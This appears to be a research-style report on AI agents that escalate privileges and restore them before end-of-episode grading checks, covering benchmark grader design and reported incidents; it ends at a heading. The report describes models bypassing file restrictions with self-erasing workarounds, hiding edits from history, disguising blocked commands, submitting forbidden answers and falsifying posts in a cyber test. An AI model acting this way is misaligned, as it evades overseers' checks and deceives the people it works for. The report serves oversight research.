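# AI agents that raise their privileges and restore them before the final check

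## Agents, privileges and checks at the end of an episode

An AI agent is a program in which a language model operates other software to carry out a task. The model reads an instruction, writes a command or a call to a tool, receives the result and writes the next command, until it declares the task finished or runs out of turns. Businesses now run agents in customer service and in their internal systems, where the agents' commands have lasting effects such as moving money, deleting files and changing settings. Whoever runs an agent has to decide how much it can access and then check whether it did the job, usually by looking at the result once the agent has stopped.

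### Episodes and rewards

An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the starting state to the point where a grader scores the work. A state is the condition of the agent's surroundings at one moment: the rows in a database, the files on a disk, the permission settings on those files, the accounts with a live session. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. If the episode starts in state $s_0$ and the agent takes $T$ actions, the trajectory is

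$$s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, s_2, \dots, a_T, s_T.$$

What counts as "state" is partly a choice. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides it into persistent stores, such as databases and payment records, and session state, which covers whether a user has logged in and what the conversation has established so far. *$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also includes the history of the episode, meaning every action, observation and message. The choice matters because a grader that compares states can compare only what its designers included in them.

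Reinforcement learning turns a grade into behaviour. The grade takes the form of a number, the reward, and training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to act as it did in the episodes that scored well. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, describe a common version of the procedure, which they applied to AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The model attempts the same task many times. Automatic tests grade each attempt after it ends, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward, $\bar{r}$, from each attempt's reward, $r_i$, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Researchers call the result the advantage:

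$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The program changes the model's parameters to make what the model wrote in the passing attempts more probable and what it wrote in the failing ones less probable. The updated model then makes a new batch of attempts.

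An AppWorld episode can run to dozens of turns, and everything the model wrote in a passing episode gets the same +1.73, whether or not a given step helped. Models can still learn a lot from this coarse signal. With no reward except the verdict at the end, Pu and colleagues raised a small open model, Qwen3-14B, by more than 50 percentage points, to 86.9% of the tasks in AppWorld's standard test set. Other teams grade a little more finely. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fraction of tests that pass as the training reward and keeps all-or-nothing grading for evaluation. Under either scheme, the reward depends only on tests that run when the episode is over.

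### What an agent can do and what it may do

A privilege is something an agent is technically able to read, change or run at a given moment. Computer systems grant privileges in several ways. On a shared computer, each file has permissions that determine who can read it, change it or run it as a program. An administrator account overrides most of these restrictions, and some systems let an ordinary user borrow the administrator's powers for a single command. An access token is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service with each request, in place of a password. The service allows whatever the token covers, often only until an expiry time. Cloud providers also use roles, which are named sets of permissions (such as permission to read billing records) that a person or program takes on while a job requires them.

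Privileges are settings that an agent with the right privilege can change. An administrator can give everyone access to a file and revoke it a minute later. A program that can assign roles may be able to assign itself a role and later remove it. An agent's permissions can therefore change during an episode, and the ones it has at the end may not be the ones it worked under.

Authorisation is what the user or operator has permitted the agent to do, which may be less than its privileges allow. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and runs it under her own account, the agent can open her email and delete her other projects, but she asked for neither. She may also ask for something the account's privileges don't allow, such as installing certain software. She has then authorised the installation, but she may not have authorised the agent to get around the restriction.

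Customer-service benchmarks have a smaller version of the same gap between privileges and authorisation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent tools for working on a company's database, a written policy to follow, and a customer to serve, played by another language model. The tools are the agent's privileges, and the policy sets the limits of its authorisation. The retail part has fifteen tools, seven of which can change data. The tools block some breaches of the policy but carry out others. For instance, a shop's policy might allow refunds for only thirty days while its refund tool accepts orders of any age. An agent that refunded a two-year-old order would then exceed its authorisation while staying within its privileges.

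Software can enforce privileges much more easily than authorisation. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, rebuilt eighteen of the retail tasks so that, in one version, the tools belong to six participants. Before any call runs, a program checks that the participant proposing it owns the tool and that the inputs are admissible. This stops participants from using each other's tools, but it can't establish that the customer wanted the order changed.

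Some tasks require an agent to gain privileges, so a growing set of privileges is not by itself a sign of trouble. In the banking tasks added to the τ-bench family in 2026, the agent has to find some of its tools in the company's documents and unlock them before it can call them. It therefore ends such an episode able to do more than it could at the start.

### How a final-state check works

A final-state check examines the state at the end of an episode, either alone or compared with the starting state or an expected state. τ-bench compares the final state with an expected one. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines the benchmark's grading code, which grades a retail task roughly as follows.

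1. The benchmark loads a fresh copy of the shop's database, and the simulated customer opens the conversation with a request.
2. The agent talks to the customer and calls tools. Some calls only look things up, while others change the database.
3. When the conversation ends, the grader computes a hash of the database. A hash is a short fingerprint of a body of data: identical contents give identical hashes, and in practice any difference in the contents gives a different one.
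4. The grader resets the database to its starting contents and runs the reference actions, a list of tool calls that the benchmark stores as a correct solution. It computes a hash of the result.
5. The grader compares the two hashes. It also searches the agent's messages for anything the customer had to be told, such as a price. The episode passes if the hashes match and the required information is there.

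The order of these steps matters. Chen's own test program read the database again after the reset in step 4, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

An agent fails if any data covered by the hash differs from the expected state. For example, an agent fails if it processes the right return but also changes the customer's address and leaves it changed. This is fair only if the task has a single correct outcome, and the simulated customer's instructions in τ-bench are carefully written to allow only one. However, the expected state in step 4 contains only the outcome of the reference actions, not the steps an agent should take to reach it.

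Later versions added more kinds of check. Barres and colleagues list five in τ²-bench: the database comparison, a search of the conversation for required information, assertions about particular conditions in the final state (such as whether the customer's phone service is connected), plain-language judgements about the conversation, and a comparison of tool calls with the reference solution. This last check tests only whether every call in the reference solution took place, so it doesn't penalise extra calls. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most tasks leave such additional checks out of the main reward.

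The current version as of 2026 is *𝜏³-Bench*, which was released in March by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It corrected many of the older tasks and added voice conversations and the banking domain, where success still depends on whether the agent made the right updates to the database. Harbor's package of the benchmark, *tau3-bench*, has 375 tasks across airline, retail, telecom and banking. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a September addition to the same family, tests a coding agent by having it build a customer-service agent, then grading that agent on the final database and on what it told its customers.

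AppWorld simulates nine apps, including Gmail, Venmo and a file system, and has 750 tasks by the count in *ProST* (2025). Its designers hand-wrote tests for each task, instead of specifying one expected database, and these tests examine what changed between the first state and the last. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, audited the grader in software version 0.1.3.post1, which runs on data version 0.1.0. One task is to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which database tables changed, confirm that nobody edited or deleted an existing request, and match each new request to the share the coworker owed.

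Abrich borrows two terms from the theory of program specification. The postcondition is the change the user asked for, and the frame condition is that everything else stays as it was. τ-bench tests both at once with its hash. AppWorld checks the frame condition with individually written tests, and Abrich found that they miss some extra changes. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report on a voice agent, describes tests with a similar split. One check requires certain values in the final state, and another fails the episode if the agent wrote to records that the reference solution leaves alone.

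*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) studied an older AppWorld release, 0.1.0, in which agents log in to apps and receive access tokens. Logging out puts the token on a blacklist, which the program keeps outside the database. The recorded database changes therefore leave out part of the information about which tokens still worked, and a grader that compares only those changes cannot check that part of the agent's access.

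### Why graders look at the end

Final-state checks are cheap because comparing two databases takes no human reader and no second model to act as judge. This matters for training, which needs grades in bulk. If all attempts at a task pass, or all fail, the advantage formula gives zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from that task. Pu and colleagues calculate that when a model solves a hard task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only a 34% chance of containing both a pass and a failure, compared with 81% for a group of 32. A hard task therefore needs dozens of graded episodes each time it comes up, and few developers could pay people to read them all.

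The checks are also repeatable, since the same final database gets the same grade every time. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing evaluation methods, notes that because τ-bench compares the outcome with a known goal state, a program can measure objectively whether the agent did what the customer asked. Repeatability matters most when measuring an agent's reliability. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which measures how often an agent succeeds at a task in all of $k$ separate attempts. When Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the retail tasks, it succeeded in 79% of single attempts, but its pass^4 score was 58%. If the database grader graded the same outcome inconsistently, part of that drop might come from the grader.

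I think the weightiest consideration is probably the variety of good routes.

An agent can look up an order before or after it asks the customer to confirm, and a customer can change their mind halfway through. Because the agent, the simulated user and the environment all shape the sequence of actions, *A Matter of TASTE* judges success by the resulting state of the world. A grader that required the reference sequence would fail a lot of good work. Shi and colleagues rely on the same tolerance, since a developer can divide the job among several models or design the tools in any way, and the agent passes as long as it leaves the database in the right state and gives customers the right information.

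Cao and colleagues point out that outcome grading gives an agent that bypasses authorisation on its way to the right result the same score as one that follows every required step. If an agent can change permissions, it can raise its own access partway through an episode, use that access, and restore the original setting before it stops. The two snapshots then match, so the check doesn't detect the temporary change.

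## What counts as escalating and then restoring

A definition has to refer to what the agent did between the first and last permission snapshots, because matching snapshots don't prove that it raised its access and restored it. The snapshots also match if the agent never changed its permissions, or if it raised them with the user's approval and then restored them.

Privilege escalation means gaining or using privileges beyond those authorised for the task. It is transient escalation when four conditions hold:

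1. The agent has a privilege that exceeds its authorisation.
2. The agent uses that privilege.
3. The agent reverses the change that gave it the privilege.
4. The reversal comes before the check.

In symbols, let $P_t$ be the set of privileges the agent has at step $t$, and $D_t$ the set it has authorisation to use. Take a privilege $x$ that the agent lacked at the start. The agent uses $x$ at step $u$ and gives it up at a later step $r$, and the check runs after step $c$:

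$$x \in P_u, \qquad x \notin D_u, \qquad x \notin P_r, \qquad u < r \le c.$$

The last condition makes the definition relative to a particular check. A check run between $u$ and $r$ could have found the extra privilege still in place. Use includes reading as well as changing things. An agent that raises its access and lowers it again without using it has escalated but gained nothing from it.

An agent can escalate without changing any settings. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is assigned to one release but uses an account that can cancel any job in the software project. If the agent cancels a colleague's job, it has escalated, but the escalation isn't transient because there is no raised setting to restore.

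Authorisation can also shrink during an episode, which is why $D$ has a subscript. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment with approval and carries it out after the owner has withdrawn the approval, because the service still accepts the request. Seventeen security advisories for three agent products document related failures, all since fixed. In twelve, the approval didn't cover what the agent executed, and in five, the approval remained in effect after the facts behind it had changed.

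### Why intent is not a condition

An agent may lower its access again to avoid detection, or because it has learned to tidy up. It issues the same commands in either case, and the final-state check misses both. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a capable agent that goes past its boundaries "while genuinely trying to do a good job", through steps that each feel reasonable. A definition that required an intent to hide would exclude such an agent.

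Intent is also hard to establish. Kanchi's study uses a detector that ignores intent and checks only whether the system permitted an action, whether the written assignment gave the resource to someone else, and whether the action changed that resource. Two of the eight models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3-Coder, returned no text on 92–96% of calls, so Kanchi could count their actions but had almost no evidence of why they took them.

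Intent affects what a developer does next. Clearer instructions may be enough if the agent misread the original ones, but an agent that hides its access will probably try to get around the next check too.

The agent doesn't have to cause harm either. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user named Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, but the agent archives and deletes some itself. She checks and finds that she has lost nothing important, but she hadn't delegated those actions to the agent. The paper's benchmark, AuthorizationBench, therefore gives each task one list of completion criteria and a separate list of actions outside the authorisation, and grades the whole trajectory against each.

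### Definitions based on need

In January 2026, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, defined escalation by what a request needs. Let $M_q$ be the minimal set of actions that fulfils the user's request $q$. An agent escalates if it takes any action $a$ such that

$$a \notin M_q.$$

Actions here include tool calls, with all their inputs, and messages to other agents. The definition suits the attacks that Ji and colleagues wanted to stop. For example, if a user asks an agent to read a new text message, and the message contains an instruction to uninstall an app, uninstalling the app clearly goes beyond what the user needed.

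The definition is too strict for ordinary work. Suppose a shop's agent looks up a customer's address before making a refund that doesn't depend on it. The lookup is outside the minimal set even if the shop's policy lets the agent read addresses. A second look at the order to confirm the refund is also outside the set, as is a call that fails because of a typing error. A request may also have several minimal sets, for example when the agent can find a customer by email address or by name and postcode. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the set is often unknown in advance. Their defence instead uses labels on tools and rules about the flow of information.

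Need can also be too lenient a standard. If an agent can install the software a user asked for only by getting around a restriction, then getting around it belongs to the minimal set. On a literal reading, it wouldn't count as escalation, even though nobody with the right to lift the restriction agreed to it.

Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. This keeps their problem manageable but excludes agents that raise their access on their own initiative. AuthorizationBench's results count against the assumption, because agents exceeded their authorisation in 23.5% of trajectories under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% under malicious instructions.

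*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, closer to the four conditions. An action counts if the user's prompt didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either writes something or reads from a sensitive location. In one scenario, a user asks for a folder to be tidied and the agent deletes a backup file with the only copy of some production credentials. Harmless extra lookups no longer count. However, the benchmark's designers have to list the sensitive locations in advance, such as the command history and the folder of login keys, so reading a secret kept anywhere else doesn't count.

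### Refused requests, expired tokens and incomplete restorations

The state can be the same before and after a request because the system refused it. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) reports an episode in which an agent working as "alice" tried to resolve a support ticket but named a different identity, "audit", as the resolver. The simulated system refused, and hashes of the state before and after the request matched. The agent then repeated the request as alice, and the system resolved the ticket. This episode fails the first two conditions because the agent never had the extra privilege and so couldn't use it. Gao notes that scoring only the final state omits the agent's recovery from the refusal, and that counting every request as an executed change misdescribes what happened. Refused requests may still indicate what the agent would do behind a weaker barrier.

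Access can also end without any action by the agent. In one arrangement Santos-Grueiro proposes, an approval service issues a grant that covers one exact change, works once and expires. The service that makes the change uses up the grant in the same operation. The agent then has less access than before, but it hasn't restored anything, and the access was authorised.

A token that the agent had no right to obtain is a harder case. If the agent uses the token and lets it expire, it has escalated, and a final-state check that runs after the expiry may well miss the escalation. The case still fails the third condition because the agent reversed nothing, so a monitor that looks for a restoring command won't find one.

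Other restorations leave something behind. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi then tested some standard undo methods. In SQLite, a common database program, creating a table with automatic numbering and then deleting it left an empty internal table. In Git, which keeps the history of a software project, the documented way to undo a commit restored the files but lost the markers of an in-progress merge.

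These tests didn't involve permissions, but restoring permissions can be incomplete in the same way. Suppose an agent creates a second account with administrator privileges, uses it, and deletes it. If the account still works, the third condition fails and the agent has simply escalated. If only an empty folder remains, the privilege is gone and the episode is a transient escalation that left a trace. A final-state check will find the folder only if its designers included folders in the state. Waghmare and Sufi made a similar choice when they compared the tables and rows of their SQLite databases and ignored how SQLite laid out the file on disk.

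### What restoration cannot undo

In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the database researcher Jim Gray separates "protected" actions, which a system can undo, from "real" ones, which it can't, such as a machine handing out cash. He likens a database's undo log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back to the entrance, but that didn't undo his killing of the Minotaur.

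An agent can usually restore a permission setting, but it may not be able to undo what it did while the setting was changed. If it read a confidential file, restoring the file's permissions doesn't remove the contents from the text the model is working from, or from anything the agent writes afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi put disclosure to outsiders in their "irreversible" class, and no backup can move it to a lower class. The guarantees of Santos-Grueiro's system likewise don't cover information already disclosed.

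*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an email cannot be unsent. It distinguishes such actions from those that a system can compensate for afterwards, such as a charge that it can refund, and requires explicit authorisation for actions that it cannot compensate for.

The agent also keeps what it obtained with the extra privileges. If it made itself an administrator to look up the answers to a test, it can still use those answers in its finished work after giving up the role. The final state then includes the results of the extra access without showing that the agent ever had it.

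Restoring a saved state can remove the evidence of an action but leave its effect in place. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines agents that return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. If an agent makes a payment through an outside service after the checkpoint, going back erases the agent's own record of the payment, but the service has already taken the money. The restored agent may then pay again.

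### When an agent should undo its own changes

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue of software weaknesses that recommends programs drop elevated privileges immediately after the operation that requires them. An agent that uses administrator privileges with permission and then gives them up is following this advice.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, ask more generally when an agent should undo what it has done. They were studying impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward for moving its surroundings away from a baseline and can thereby encourage it to move them back. They discuss two examples from earlier work:

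- A robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. After collecting the reward, the robot puts the vase back on the belt, because that is where the vase would have been if the robot had done nothing.
- A robot opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase in the house, so it should close the door behind it.

The conveyor belt robot undoes what its task was meant to achieve, while the shopping robot undoes only something it did along the way. Lindner and colleagues conclude that it is desirable to undo states that were instrumental to the task, but undesirable to undo the consequences of completing it.

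*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the source of the door example, had already made the answer depend on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. It suggests letting the agent undo anything, but rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent gains nothing by undoing the task itself. Lindner and colleagues, who regard the problem as unsolved, raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also lead it to ignore harm that comes with the completed state. Some tasks have no distinct finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

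A raised permission is nearly always a means, like the open door, so by this rule the agent should lower it again. That seems right even if the agent had no authority to raise it. An agent that made itself an administrator was wrong to take and use that access, but staying one exposes the system to further mistakes and to anyone who gains control of the agent.

But the rule doesn't account for the fact that a changed setting may be the only sign, to the people responsible for a system, that someone has raised their access. Gray describes how accountants never alter the books. They annotate a mistake and add a new entry that compensates for it, so the books remain a complete history. An agent could likewise restore a setting and leave a record that it had changed it. If it raised its access without authority, the four conditions would still hold, but the user could find out and respond.

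Restoring an old setting can also do damage if other people have acted since. *Low impact agency* (2023) warns that reversing changes made long ago may cause severe harm, because others may have made decisions that depend on them. Reversing recent changes can cause problems too. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterward, and then restored the whole file from a saved copy. This erased the later edit in all eight trials. The same could happen with permissions if an administrator tightened a setting while the agent was working and the agent then wrote back the older, looser value. One policy in the experiment avoided the loss by restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent did.

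### Five example episodes

This report tests measures, monitors and logs on the same five invented episodes, each 100 steps long. Level 1 is the agent's ordinary privilege, and level 5 is administrator access. A protected operation is one that level 1 doesn't allow. In every episode, the agent completes its task, ends at level 1, and leaves nothing that the final-state check would flag.

| Episode | What the agent does | Steps above level 1 | Authorised? |
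|---|---|---|---|
| A | Holds level 5 in steps 40 to 45, carries out two protected operations, then restores level 1 | 6 | No |
| B | Holds level 5 for one step, reads one secret, then restores level 1 | 1 | No |
| C | Does exactly what it does in A | 6 | Yes |
| D | Rises to level 2 twelve times, each time for two steps and one protected operation | 24 | No |
| E | Raises, uses and restores its access in an outside service | None that the environment records | No |

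Episode A most clearly meets all four conditions. In it, an agent that has to repair a weekly sales report might give itself administrator access to the company database and read two tables that are off-limits to it.

In B the agent changes nothing with its extra access, but it still knows the secret afterwards. Kanchi's test counts only changes to someone else's resources, so it wouldn't count the read. Qu and colleagues' definition would include the read if the secret was in one of the listed locations.

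C fails only the first condition. Its commands are the same as A's, so a grader cannot tell the two apart without a record of what the user permitted. Under the definition based on need, C would be an escalation whenever the agent could have done the task without level 5, even though the user had agreed to it.

D is closer to the gradual drift that *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* describes. The agent never goes more than one level above its ordinary privilege or stays there for more than two steps, but it performs twelve protected operations, compared with two in A.

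In E, the agent escalates in a system outside the environment, such as a cloud storage service where it assigns itself a broader role and later removes it. The environment's records show the agent at level 1 for all 100 steps. The final-state check would pass the episode even if the agent had kept the role.

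## What has been observed in AI systems

A real episode from early 2026 closely resembles episode A. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety test results, describes an earlier version of the model that got around a file restriction with a workaround that disabled itself after running. Anthropic published the card in April and gave the model only to selected partners for defensive security work, because the model was skilled at exploiting software flaws.

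The episode took place inside Anthropic, in a session of its programming agent, Claude Code. The model needed to edit files but lacked permission. After a long search, it found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the workaround to disable itself afterwards and ran commands to clean up. In another passage, apparently about the same episode, Anthropic reports that the model also took steps to keep its edits out of the Git change history.

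This fits the four conditions for transient escalation. The model had a privilege beyond its authorisation, used it, and removed the source of that privilege before the check, which in this case was whatever comparison of files a person made later.

### Tidying up or hiding

The model wrote in a code comment that the cleanup would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic accepts this as technically plausible. Programmers compare versions of a project to see what has changed, and leftover temporary code would clutter the comparison.

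Anthropic also examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. One tool separates activations into "features", patterns that researchers label by looking at the texts in which each pattern is strongest. Another, the activation verbaliser, describes activations in ordinary words. While the model planned its workaround, features associated with backdoors and malware were active. While it ran the cleanup commands, features related to strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

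The two readings are hard to tell apart because they predict the same result. A model that wanted a "clean" comparison would keep the workaround out of it, and so would a model that wanted to hide the workaround. The model may have had both aims.

The internal evidence doesn't settle the question either. Code that runs with borrowed privileges and then removes itself resembles malware whatever its purpose, so a malware feature may be active because the model recognises the resemblance. In another episode, in which the model had been searching for login credentials, Anthropic artificially strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", and the model often refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening of such features made the unwanted action more common. An active feature therefore suggests that the model represented its action as risky or wrong, but doesn't show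 whether this made the action more or less likely. The verbaliser's phrase is more specific, but it is a program's paraphrase of numbers, and there is no independent record of the model's intention to check it against.

There is also reason to be wary of the comment. Another early version had been told to take only read-only actions, but it needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It wrote a command that would have posted the comment and included a message describing the command as a dry run that would post nothing. When the system denied the command, the model called the attempt an accident.

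On balance, the evidence supports concealment in the self-disabling case, and Anthropic classes it as a cover-up. But most of that evidence comes from tools that only the developer could use, so a user who saw only the commands and the comment would have had little basis for judging whether it was concealment.

The motive is much clearer in a second episode because the model wrote it down. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote a search that was accidentally too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without disclosing its source. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The model had changed no settings, so it had nothing to restore.

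In a third episode, Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews commands before they run, stopped the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried again with the elevation disguised. Auto mode blocked the second attempt too, so the model never obtained the elevated permissions.

### How often it happens

Anthropic gives several rates for Mythos Preview, mostly for earlier versions, and they have different denominators:

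| Behaviour | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the model seemed to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal | Under 0.001% | Interactions in internal testing |
| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million | Claude Code transcripts |
| Attempts to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% | Completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% | Completions |
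| Escalating access when blocked | About 0.2% | Training episodes |
| Getting past network restrictions to download a shortcut | About 0.01% (attempts: 0.05%) | Training episodes |

A transcript is the record of a whole session, and a completion is a single model response. A long session contains many completions, so the same behaviour has a lower rate per completion than per session. If 0.01% of completions contained an attempt and attempts were spread evenly, a session of 100 completions would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one.

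The cover-up rates also depend on what the monitoring can recognise. Anthropic notes that none of the restriction-dodging attempts that it detected were subtle. The model may rarely have tried to be subtle, or the monitoring may have missed the subtle attempts. The company adds that cover-ups may be more common in settings where the possibility of one is more salient.

The 0.2% figure, or about 200 flagged episodes per 100,000 transcripts, comes from a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from across the training process. A program using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised each transcript and flagged surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read some of the results. In some flagged episodes, the model reached a command line from an interface meant to restrict it, or recovered information that the task had deliberately hidden. The model sometimes did these things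 even when told not to. The rate doesn't separate out episodes in which the model later restored its original access, and a summary of a long session could easily omit a short cleanup command.

Anthropic found no clear cover-up by the final version of Mythos Preview, but for behaviour this rare, it takes an enormous sample to establish much. If the true rate were one in a million, a reviewer would need to read about three million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, even with a method that never missed one. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use and adjusted the training several times in response. Nearly all of these incidents, including all of the most severe, involved earlier versions.

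Training may have affected escalation and concealment differently. Anthropic took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the trained model and the original model from before this stage of training continue them. The trained model cheated on tasks and overreached more often than the original, but was modestly less likely to deceive or conceal. The comparison is rough, since the cut-off transcripts may already have hinted at misbehaviour. Some concealment also remained in training. In one episode, the researchers found internal signs that the model was working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions, though none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

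### What the 24-hour test missed

Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours of safety testing, a step it had not taken with earlier models. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of assessment, which included giving the model a week's worth of real prompts from the company's coding agents and having security specialists try to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. The testers found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, but they noticed that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side-tasks without alerting a monitor.

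The test missed the most concerning behaviours, which were found only later, through monitored use. Anthropic says the automated tester had trouble imitating very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to appear in a small number of sessions. It also says that restricting the model to a small group of users limited the variety of work it was given, and that the short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Rarity alone would have been enough for the test to miss these behaviours, because behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 interactions will almost certainly not appear in a few thousand.

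### Obstacles and escalation

Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked access that its task required, or when a bug or outage blocked it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of situation with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios released in June. In each scenario, an agent receives a task and six tools. Any of the six can complete the task, but three carry more privilege than the others. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also access the user's emails and files.

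Yang and colleagues make the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, with errors such as a lost connection that have nothing to do with privilege. The agent can retry the tool, switch to another narrow one, or move to a broader one, within a limit of five turns. Let $U_i$ be the set of adequate tools that the agent hasn't yet ruled out at step $i$, and $p(t)$ the privilege level of tool $t$. Choosing a tool $t_h$ is over-privileged if a less privileged tool would still do:

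$$\exists\, t_\ell \in U_i \quad \text{with} \quad p(t_\ell) < p(t_h).$$

Six of the eleven models made such a choice in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (55.9%), had the highest rates. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%.

The tool failures had a large effect even on the more careful models. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 of 544 scenarios. It switched to one in 13 more after one narrow tool failed, and in another 35 after two failed. In total, it used a high-privilege tool in 53 scenarios (9.7%), and 48 of those followed a failure.

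Some of these choices look fairly forgivable, since a person who had seen two tools fail might well reach for a broader one before trying the third. The agent also had permission to use all six tools, so an over-privileged choice in ToolPrivBench goes beyond what the task needs but not beyond what the agent is allowed to do. By this report's definition it isn't privilege escalation, though it would be under a definition based on need, like that of Ji and colleagues. The benchmark gives some evidence of how readily agents move to higher privilege when they meet an obstacle, but it doesn't measure whether they give the privilege up again.

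### An agent that edited its earlier activity

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found agents acting against real people during a cybersecurity test. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%.

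In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. When somebody challenged the proposal, the agent edited what it had already posted to make it seem innocent. It also considered continuing under another name. A human maintainer rejected the code. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, drawing on AISI's technical report, adds that the agent claimed to have left the malicious code in by mistake while developing the change, and used another invented person to vouch for this story as if they had checked it independently.

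The agent was exceeding its authorisation, but it had no raised permission to restore, because AISI had given it the internet access. Instead, it altered the record of its actions. It did gain new privileges at one point, when a GitHub user ran the suspicious code in an isolated container to see what it did. According to Chaos Labs, the agent briefly had full administrator control there. It looked for login credentials, found none, and tried to make its access last rather than restore the earlier privileges.

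AISI discovered the activity when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents. AISI found no resulting harm and stresses that the agents did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in.

Experts disagree about how far the test's results apply to agents in ordinary use. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasises that people gave these agents the tools and a flawed, permissive environment: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, gives more weight to the fact that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when those routes look useful. AISI's account partly supports both views.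 Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. But in other runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

The agent may also have believed that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated versions of the original challenge. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. These findings are some reason to doubt the explanations agents give for their actions, including the comment about clean file comparisons, although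 a different model wrote that comment.

### Later tests and monitoring

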